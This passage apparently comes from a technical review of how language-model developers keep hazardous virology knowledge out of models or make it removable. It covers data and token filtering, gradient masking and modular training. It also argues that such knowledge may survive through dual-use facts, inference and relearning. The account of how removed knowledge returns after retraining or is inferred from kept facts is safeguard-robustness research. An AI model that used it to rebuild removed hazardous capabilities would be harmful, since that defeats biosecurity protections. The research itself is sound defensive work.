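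The evidence on neighbouring subjects is discouraging. In their Zephyr experiment, Wang and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set and tested the model on MMLU questions about topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Accuracy on those questions fell from 60.8% to 48.7% despite the projection. In a separate test, retained knowledge held up when they moderately reduced the amount of Wikipedia text but deteriorated when they reduced it much further.

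RepSelect did better, keeping MMLU scores within 1% to 2% of the original on all the models tested. The benign biology text in its retain set probably helped. But the WikiText limit that Sondej and Yang used, like an MMLU average, can hide damage to a single subject. If immunology made up 0.1% of WikiText, doubling the loss on immunology could raise the overall loss by only about 0.1%.

The obvious remedy is to supply more benign examples from the subjects at risk. In Ronchetti's measurements of the middle and later layers, protecting 95% of benign activity took 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 questions, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. The share grew more slowly than the number of questions, which is a good sign, but it hadn't stopped growing, so some of the activity on the last 400 questions must have fallen outside the directions that the first 100 revealed.

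Protecting 99% of the activity on all 500 questions took up 59% of the dimensions. These questions covered the benign side of a few dozen concepts, far less than all of virology, immunology and medicine. If a developer tried to protect all of those fields, the protected directions might include most of the ones the hazardous knowledge uses.

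## Keeping the knowledge out, or in a removable part, during training

Projection, CIR and RepSelect all start from a model that has already learned hazardous and benign biology together. Developers can also act earlier, by leaving hazardous text out of the training data or by letting only a removable part of the network learn from it. Neither approach later pushes shared weights in a harmful direction, so both avoid one major cause of collateral loss. But someone still has to decide which text is hazardous, and a model trained on less biology may also be worse at medicine.

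### How a filter goes wrong

In data filtering, a classifier scores each document by how hazardous it seems, and the developer discards those above some threshold before training begins. The model still learns from any hazardous documents that score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but also discards more harmless text, including science the model would otherwise have learned.

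Researchers describe this trade-off with two percentages. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of discarded documents that were hazardous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite a biology classifier with 98% recall and 44% precision. For every 100 hazardous documents, such a classifier discards 98, along with about 125 harmless ones (98 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 223 discarded in total). Those harmless documents are the ones that look most like the hazardous ones, so many of them probably come from virology and neighbouring fields.

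Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to remove every page that quoted any French.

### Filtering whole documents

The classifier in that example came from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to keep the knowledge in WMDP-Bio out of new models. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of key terms from the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected as a forget set. About 8% of the training documents contained at least two of these terms. A filter that uses only the blocklist discards all of these documents, even if the terms appear in advice on avoiding the spread of pathogens. In a more careful version, the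 classifier checks each of them and can keep the harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate model with 6.9 billion weights for each version of the filter. The last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens contained more high-quality and specialised text than the rest. Using the classifier in this final phase cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers still preferred to discard too much rather than too little, so they removed anything the classifier scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2.0%.

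| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Compared with no filter, the blocklist with the classifier in the final phase halved the model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions and left MMLU almost unchanged. All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a harder version of the test, in which the model doesn't see the options together and is scored by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answers. The blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and didn't consistently remove more hazardous knowledge, although a 1.7-point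 difference between single models could be chance. The rise in the general average came mostly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it doesn't show that the models improved at science.

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology, but this is little evidence about the fields closest to virology. Their test of benign biology used only high-school and college questions and left out both medical genetics and virology. A filter that discards 8% of all documents for containing terms from research on pathogens probably removes a lot of ordinary microbiology.

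Filtering's clearest advantage is that it lasts. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of related papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their WMDP-Bio scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity. In the aeroplane experiment, training on retained pictures brought back what the networks had unlearned. A filtered model has no such dormant knowledge, so a developer can probably teach it additional benign science with less risk. O'Brien and colleagues didn't try further training on immunology, which would be a harder test than Wikipedia.

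Filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Adding Circuit Breaking largely prevented this, but blocking the use of supplied papers could also hinder legitimate virologists.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the amount above chance:

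(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or benign chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing on the hazardous questions, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. Filtering can therefore also cause collateral loss, through missing text rather than damaged weights.

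A classifier that does well on a test set can also make a poor filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried six classifiers, and the most accurate on their test set of artificial documents was a large language model following written instructions. When they used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

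### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford came closest to testing whether filtering training data can keep out hazardous knowledge without damaging a related science. They tried to stop a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities, even without filtering.

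Their main idea was to filter single tokens. One of their training documents, an article about growing vegetables in water, mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can target just the words about disease. They tried two methods, masking and removal. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training program ignores its errors in predicting them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

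To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked out 600 medical features with the help of another language model. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token they had already counted. This let them label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training text would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier on a sample of these labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term.

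A comparison of token filtering and document filtering used models with 521 million weights and removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than models trained with document filtering. This is because document filtering also removed many non-medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical.

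The difference grew with model size. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as each filtered one. For the largest model, this was about a 7,000th of the filtered model's compute with token removal, and about a 30th with document filtering. The gap is smaller when measured by loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If every doubling of compute lowered the loss by 5%, cutting compute 7,000-fold would make the loss about 1.9 times as high, and cutting it 30-fold would make it about 1.3 times as high.

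Asking the models questions tests their knowledge more directly. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did about as well as guessing. On everyday health questions, a language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model said that a cold involves low temperatures. Scores on biology fell only slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't fall at all. The document-filtered model did about equally well on these non-medical subjects, but it had kept more medical knowledge.

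This is good evidence that a filter can separate two broad fields with little damage at the border between them. It doesn't show that a filter can remove hazardous virology and spare immunology, because the researchers counted both as medicine, the field they tried to remove, along with pathology and human physiology. MMLU's virology questions were among those they wanted the model to fail. The biology they tried to keep included non-medical genetics and biochemistry, but a model without virology or immunology would be of little use to a vaccine researcher.

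Judging by their internal activity, small token-filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, but they were much worse than unfiltered models at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. After a little extra training, the largest model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals on other topics. A developer would have a harder time getting it to refuse questions about one part of medicine while answering questions about another.

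Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter noticeably less effective, as the researchers found by flipping labels at random. The best classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all the medical data and leaves some biology data, which a large enough model can still learn from. But filters that removed more data made models somewhat worse at everything. The filter also has to run from the start of training, since starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

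Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU by retraining filtered models and RMU-treated models on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as an RMU-treated model to match an unfiltered model.

### Letting only a few weights learn biology

With Selective Gradient Masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, the model reads all of the text, but only a small set of weights learns from the part that the developer wants to remove. The developer chooses these weights before training begins and later deletes them. What happens to each passage depends on its label:

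| Label of the passage | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| To be removed | All | Removable weights only |
| To be kept | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
| No label | All | All |

For a passage about biology, the training program computes the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for weights outside the removable part. Those weights help predict the passage but don't change. For a passage labelled as another subject, the program switches off the removable weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero.

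The researchers tried this with a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. Wybitul and colleagues used the same corpus and model size in their experiment on degrees of separation. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the removable part was 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Only a tenth of the other articles had a label, and the unlabeled ones went through ordinary training.

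For comparison, the researchers trained models on data filtered in two ways. A narrow filter discarded the biology articles, and a broad filter also discarded those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. At the same loss on those three adjacent subjects, Selective Gradient Masking had removed the most biology and the broad filter the least. By the end of training, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, meaning it performed worse there. On the adjacent subjects, it performed better than the broadly filtered model but worse than the narrowly filtered one. Articles about medicine also contain biology, and the method seems to have kept some of that material out of the permanent weights.

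The model trained with the narrow filter still saw every article on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and spent more of its training on them because the biology articles were gone. Even so, it was worse at those subjects than a model trained on everything. Training on biology evidently helps a model learn medicine. Unlearning can't have caused this loss, because no unlearning was done. A more precise filter might reduce the loss but probably couldn't prevent it entirely, since some biology is also part of medicine.

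Selective Gradient Masking also reduced the model's general performance. Outside biology and related fields, the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less compute.

To test whether the biology was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on it. The model treated with RMU caught up with an ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million, and the broadly filtered and Selective Gradient Masking models each needed 92 million. If the broadly filtered model is treated as one that never learned biology, the savings formula from memory research gives savings of 86% for RMU and zero for Selective Gradient Masking. The zero slightly overstates how well Selective Gradient Masking removed the biology, because a model that is slightly worse in general also relearns more slowly. When the researchers adjusted for this, the model's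 later relearning looked much like that of a narrowly filtered model.

### Several removable modules in one model

Filtering the training data keeps the same knowledge from every user of a model. A developer who wanted one version with virology for a biosecurity laboratory and another without it for the public would have to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) that produces both versions in a single training run. Most of the researchers work at the research company AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic.

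GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network. There is one module for each sensitive subject, and the ordinary neurons form the core:

layer output = core output + (switch₁ × module₁ output) + (switch₂ × module₂ output) + …

Each switch is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). When the model trains on a virology paper, only the virology switch is on. The paper always updates the virology module, but it updates the core and other shared weights only some of the time, at a rate the developer sets. General text always updates the shared weights. Occasionally the program also turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Setting the virology switch to 0 after training has the same effect as deleting the virology module.

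Anthropic's summary of the work describes the simplest version, which freezes the general weights whenever the model learns from virology. The main experiment froze them only about half the time. Freezing them less often makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge behind when it is off. Deleting the module therefore removes only the virology knowledge stored in it, and some remains in the general weights.

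The researchers score a model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A score of 0.5 means that the model predicts text as well as the ordinary one did halfway through. They first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. It scored 0.95 on topics with their modules on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. With the deadlines module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, slightly below the 0.65 of a model trained without such stories. Both scores are this high because predicting a story mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English.

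The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49 million weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text and on the four subjects, both with their modules on and with them off. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested, while GRAM needed one. Retraining on a small sample of the removed subjects restored little knowledge of them, but it mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method included for comparison.

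Four modules give 16 possible combinations. With all four on, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on. A developer could therefore turn on only the virology module for a vetted laboratory, or the virology and cybersecurity modules together. The researchers also trained a model on filtered data, then taught it each subject through a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. This worked about as well for one subject at a time, but performance fell when they combined the adapters.

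Unlike Selective Gradient Masking, GRAM has a gap in its evidence on related science. Its main results combine web pages, code and papers into one score for general text, with no separate score for medicine or immunology. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical research, and such papers may also explain a good deal of immunology. If the module learned that immunology, deleting the module would remove it along with the virology.

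### Hazardous text without a label

If a filter misses hazardous text, the model learns from it in full. Methods that confine knowledge to removable weights can limit this damage. Early in training, the removable weights learn the subject from labelled passages. When the model later trains on an unlabelled passage on the same subject, those weights are already the most useful for predicting it, so they do most of the learning. Researchers call this absorption.

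Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then trying to remove the Spanish. They hid the labels of some of the Spanish text. With a fifth of it unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens with no restriction on which weights could learn. After the researchers deleted the removable weights, the model retained roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. The share stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The researchers also found that when nothing directed the learning, Spanish passages mainly changed the removable weights and English passages mainly changed the others, as absorption predicts.

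This protection made the model's English worse. Even with only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. But it knew less Spanish than a filtered model with equally good English, so the trade-off was still better than with filtering.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRAM when they removed the labels from half of their training data. On the subjects they had tried to remove, models trained with filtering or adapters scored 0.85, close to a model that had learned everything, while GRAM scored 0.60. This is probably the best argument for GRAM over filtering, because no developer can label trillions of tokens correctly.

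In both experiments, though, the missing labels were random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual text, such as a hazardous method in a paper on a harmless subject, and the removable weights might not respond to such text either. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question in the post that accompanies the paper. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than hazardous virology is from the rest of virology, because the two languages share few words.

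The opposite error, labeling harmless text as hazardous, receives less attention. If a classifier labels an immunology paper as virology, GRAM will store much of what the model learns from it in the virology module, and deleting that module will remove this knowledge. This does less damage than discarding the paper, because users who keep the module keep the immunology.

### Whether the methods improve with size

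In experiments so far, keeping knowledge out of larger models has worked better, relative to what they would otherwise have learned. Rathi and Radford's filters slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models. In the Spanish experiment, the share of unlabelled text that leaked into the permanent weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between a model with subjects removed and one with all of them widened steadily with size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size.

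They suggest this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model would already have learned those and would improve mainly by learning facts specific to a subject, which it can't pick up from text on other subjects.

In the GRAM paper's experiment on model size, the researchers kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The widening gap is for those three subjects, so the trend is less relevant to virology than it first appears. The accompanying post describes it as a gap in virology, which doesn't match the paper. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion weights GRAM's virology score was well off the trend, which they attribute to its settings.

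Roland and colleagues point out in their post that, despite the widening gap, larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lose. Absolute ability is what matters for biosecurity. A very large model with its virology module deleted could conceivably know more virology than a small model with nothing removed.

The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from material it finds with a search tool. It might also work out missing facts from the biology it has kept. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data in which the number of corrupted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, the filter has to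 become more accurate as the training data grows to give the same protection.

### Distance from the real problem

Among these studies, only those by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to keep out weapons-related knowledge, and both relied on WMDP questions to measure it. The others removed medicine, Spanish, all of biology, or virology papers in general, which are much broader categories than hazardous virology and easier to delimit. A classifier can recognise a biology article by its vocabulary, but it may have to identify the purpose of a laboratory method to distinguish a dangerous use from a medical one.

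The scores are also only distantly related to laboratory work. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM have results only for prediction loss, because the models were too small or too little trained for more demanding tests. Loss usually tracks ability fairly well, but a modest rise could mean that a model has lost a few crucial facts or become slightly less confident in all its predictions. None of the experiments measured whether a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker, or whether a model without its virology module could still help someone design a vaccine trial.

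Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models still did badly on medicine after some of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The effect of such training on GRAM is unknown, and Roland and colleagues think it could either strengthen or weaken the separation. Their largest model has 5 billion weights, which is small by the standards of late 2026. They also concede that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a hazardous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one.

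AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as a promising way to make models safer when anyone can download their weights. A developer could delete the virology module before releasing such a model. But Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

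## Facts with two uses and facts that can be worked out from others

Most of the losses described so far come from imperfect tools, such as updates that change shared weights and filters that discard harmless papers. There are two arguments that a model would still lose some legitimate science even if a developer used a perfect tool, one that could delete any single fact and leave everything else alone. The first is about facts that have both good and bad uses, and the second is about hazardous facts that the model could work out from what it still knows.

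### One fact with two uses

A vaccine researcher and an attacker sometimes need the same fact. If a developer removes that fact from a model to stop the attacker, the researcher cannot get it from the model either.

This argument could fail if a model could hold a fact for one purpose and lack it for another, which is conceivable because the same fact may rely on different weights in different tasks. But a model that recalls a fact only when a question sounds medical still contains the fact, so its safety depends on judging what users intend. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* gives the example of a developer who wants to help students with hacking exercises but not criminals with real attacks. Removing information can't achieve this, because both groups need the same knowledge.

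Nobody seems to have measured how much of virology has two uses, which is the more important question. Official definitions are fairly narrow. In 2012 the US government adopted a review policy for "dual-use research of concern", which covered work on 15 agents and toxins, and only where reviewers could expect one of seven kinds of effect. Because the policy classifies research projects rather than facts, it gives only a rough idea of the scale. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, covers much more, including the viral vectors used in gene therapy. Using a narrow definition puts little science at risk but leaves more of the steps leading up to the hazard in the model.

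Both definitions leave out much of virology, so the argument can't justify most of the measured damage, such as the collapse of Zephyr's and Yi's scores on introductory virology questions.

The problem of two uses differs for facts, procedures and skills. Many facts matter mainly to one kind of work, so a developer could remove some of them with little harm to medicine. Procedures are harder to separate by use. For example, growing cells in a dish involves much the same steps whether the aim is a vaccine, a cancer drug or something harmful, so a developer can't tell the purpose from the steps.

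The skill of combining facts and procedures into a working plan is the hardest to remove selectively, because it isn't specific to virology. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often localised, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact and so tend to be spread across a model's weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* is more optimistic, because skills also depend on information. For instance, a model that no longer knew Python's syntax couldn't write Python. In biology, however, the equivalent information, such as how to design a controlled experiment, is common to the whole subject.

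Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer understands certain security flaws and so fails to recognise and avoid similar ones. Similarly, a model that didn't know what made an experiment dangerous couldn't warn a laboratory that was planning to run it.

### A fact that follows from others

Suppose a train leaves at nine and takes two hours. Anyone who knows both facts can work out that it arrives at eleven. A person who forgets the arrival time can work it out again unless they also forget the departure time or the length of the journey.

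Applied to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some hazardous facts follow from benign facts that the model keeps.
2. The model is able to draw the inference.
3. To remove a hazardous fact for good, a developer therefore has to break every chain of reasoning that leads to it, by removing at least one fact from each chain.
4. Those facts have legitimate uses, so breaking the chains costs the model some legitimate knowledge.

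*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model's concept of a tiger is a big, striped cat, and its concept of a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer deletes the concept of a tiger, the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes. Deleting stripes as well would make it worse at reasoning about zebras. Even a model that had never learned about tigers could reason about them if a user described one.

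Barez and colleagues make the same argument about hazardous knowledge, suggesting that a model might rebuild a removed capability in chemistry or cybersecurity by recombining benign knowledge. They give reasons for this concern but no experiments of their own. It is also unclear how much would have to be removed to prevent this, because a great deal of basic science can be used to work out something dangerous. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent such inferences would probably go too far.

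### Why logic doesn't choose what to give up

Philosophers have studied how a perfectly logical reasoner should stop believing something, a closely related problem they call belief contraction. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory in 1985. Roughly, the reasoner must add no new beliefs, must end up with beliefs that no longer imply the one given up, and should not give up more than necessary.

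These rules usually leave several options open. Suppose the reasoner also knows that the train travels 200 kilometres at an average of 100 kilometres an hour. Forgetting the journey time is no longer enough, because it follows from the distance and the speed. There are now three ways to lose the arrival time without forgetting anything unnecessarily:

- forget the departure time
- forget the journey time and the distance
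- forget the journey time and the speed

Logic alone can't determine which of these options to choose, so the theory has the reasoner rank them by a preference from outside logic and keep whatever the best ones have in common. If all three seem equally good, the reasoner loses all four original facts, because none of them appears in every option. That is more than the reasoner would lose by choosing any one option.

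The choice of which facts to remove may also need to account for how useful each one is, not just how many are removed. If the departure time is worth 5 to passengers and each of the other facts is worth 1, forgetting the journey time and the speed loses 2, while forgetting only the departure time loses 5. A developer could likewise try to break each chain at the fact that medicine needs least. Something has to be removed to prevent the inference, but the loss could be quite small if each chain contains a fact that few scientists use.

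A language model can also fail to reach a conclusion even when it has learned every premise, so removing less than the theory requires may be enough.

### What removing the premises costs

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to invented families in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 people, along with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They use "deep unlearning" to mean removing a fact together with enough others that nobody can deduce it from the rest.

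Deeply unlearning one fact could mean removing more than ten. For over half the facts, the researchers' search found between 6 and 17 different sets whose removal would be enough, none with an unnecessary fact.

The researchers taught this material to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove only the target fact with little damage to the others. But no method could remove, on average, at least 80% of the facts needed for deep unlearning and still keep 80% of the others. When gradient ascent removed that many from Llama3-8b, the model kept 72% of the other facts. Biographical facts survived better than facts about family relationships, which were closer to the target.

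This result gives the inference argument only limited support, because the methods were trained only on the target fact. They could remove the premises it can be inferred from only as a crude side effect. The experiment didn't test what happens when a developer deliberately chooses premises to remove.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested unlearning on facts about Harry Potter. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from knowing that they have the same parents. For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched the model's own knowledge for chains of supporting facts from which the target could be inferred. They then compared three sets of facts to forget. The first held only the target facts, the second added every supporting fact they had found, and the third instead added a "minimum cut". Of all the sets of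 supporting facts whose removal would break every chain, the minimum cut is the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

The table shows the results for NPO combined with training on a retain set. The chain score runs from 0, for intact chains, to 1, for completely disrupted ones. "Neighbours unchanged" is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered the same way as before.

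| Model | Facts removed | Chain score | Neighbours unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts | 0.95 | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Minimum cut | 0.88 | 89.1% | 81.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 92.6% | 76.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 84.4% | 75.8% |

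On Qwen, removing a carefully chosen set of premises (the minimum cut) disrupted the chains nearly as much as removing all of them, and did far less damage to neighbouring facts. On Gemma, it also protected neighbouring facts but disrupted the chains much less than removing every premise did. The advantage also depends on the unlearning method. With plain gradient ascent on Qwen, 74.5% of answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same after the minimum cut was removed, compared with 70.7% after all the premises were removed. MMLU scores hardly changed in any condition, even when four-fifths of Gemma's answers about neighbouring facts had changed.

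Scale is a further problem for biosecurity, where there are many facts to remove. On Qwen, the average chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The weighting would also need to change, because it protects the facts the model predicts with the most confidence, which aren't necessarily the ones a doctor needs.

Both experiments measured whether the premises survived, but not how often a model used them to work out the missing fact. Family trees also have unusually exact rules. According to *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearning of scientific claims remains largely unexplored, so it isn't clear how many chains lead to a typical fact in virology.

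### Whether models make the inference

Models can work out facts that their training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city it was paired with was at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, the model could often name City 50337's country or a food people eat there. It did this without writing out any reasoning and without seeing the distances again.

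The researchers also found that models trained on individual coin flips could state whether a coin was biased, and that models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could often define the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. Such inference matters for data filtering as well as unlearning, because a filter might remove every document that states a hazardous fact but leave indirect evidence of it in many others.

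However, the models were unreliable and failed to learn some functions at all. They also had about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, all pointing to the same simple answer. Evidence for a hazardous fact would probably be sparser and mixed with a lot of irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes other forms of inference, such as reasoning by elimination and cases where removed knowledge survives under an equivalent description. Someone who has forgotten a train's platform, for example, can work it out by elimination if they still know that it is either 1 or 2 and that 1 is closed.

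In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work out something harder by deliberate reasoning. They made three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. The models could run code, and a copy of the unlearned model gave feedback on failed attempts.

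Without hints, Gemma-4-12B solved 35% of the problems on average. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, solved 30%, while the ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved only 7%. Nine of the algorithms, including all six rated hardest, were never recovered by any model. A step-by-step explanation in ordinary language raised the averages to 73% for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 47% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

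The recovery rates without hints could be too high or too low as a measure of reasoning. Unlearning doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is gone, so some successes may come from memory, and the researchers treat the rates as an approximate upper bound. But unlearning may also have damaged the models' reasoning, which would make the rates too low. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition test fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one algorithm and to 53% after it unlearned another, and it recovered neither without hints.

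The experiment supports the inference argument for simple algorithms but does not settle it for difficult ones. These models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, are also too small to show what a leading model of late 2026 could work out.

### Features that occur together

If hazardous and benign content tend to occur together, erasing every trace of one removes part of the other. This statistical version of the argument doesn't depend on the model reasoning.

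Research on concept erasure makes this precise. A concept here is a label, such as whether a passage is about a particular subject. Erasing it means editing a model's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict the label from them. *LEACE* (2023) considers linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the features. It proves that they can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every feature has zero covariance with the concept, meaning that no feature is higher or lower on average when the concept is present. It then derives the smallest edit that reduces these covariances to zero.

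For a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes a single direction, which corresponds to the best linear guess at the concept. Suppose the representations also encode a benign feature linearly, and its correlation with that guess is ρ. The share of the benign feature's variation that a linear method can still recover is then

1 − ρ²

With a correlation of 0.3, 91% survives. With 0.6, it is 64%, and with 0.9 only 19%.

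Newer erasers try to protect chosen information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which blocks linear classifiers as LEACE does but preserves the covariance between the representations and a chosen task. As with a retain set, the developer has to know in advance what to protect.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) covers classifiers of every kind. If nothing in the edited representation reveals the concept, then

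information kept ≤ H(representation | concept)

The right-hand side is an entropy, the number of bits needed to identify the original representation when the concept is already known. The edited version can keep more information than this only if it also reveals at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit kept.

Suppose each passage is either hazardous or benign and concerns either the lungs or the skin, with all four combinations equally common. Identifying a passage's combination takes two bits. Erasing the hazard label leaves up to one bit, which is enough to record the organ, so erasure need not remove any benign information.

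Now suppose 90% of the hazardous passages are about the lungs and 90% of the benign ones are about the skin. Perfect erasure can then keep at most 0.47 bits of information, which may not be useful. For example, an eraser could reach that limit by recording only whether each passage is about the usual organ for its group, but without the hazard label, this record doesn't help identify the organ.

These limits hold for any edit to a representation, while the gradient conditions apply only to a single small update. But the limits are about erasing labels on text, which is a different problem from removing a fact from a model's weights. Perfect erasure is also stricter than biosecurity requires, because developers can accept a model that recognizes hazardous passages as long as it can't help anyone cause harm.

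Some correlations are avoidable. In the example, the developer could weaken the link between the lungs and the hazard by collecting more benign passages about the lungs. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish incidental spread from unavoidable spread. A better dataset can break a link that comes from how people happen to write, but not one that exists because the hazardous and benign work use the same biology.

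### When an inference is out of reach

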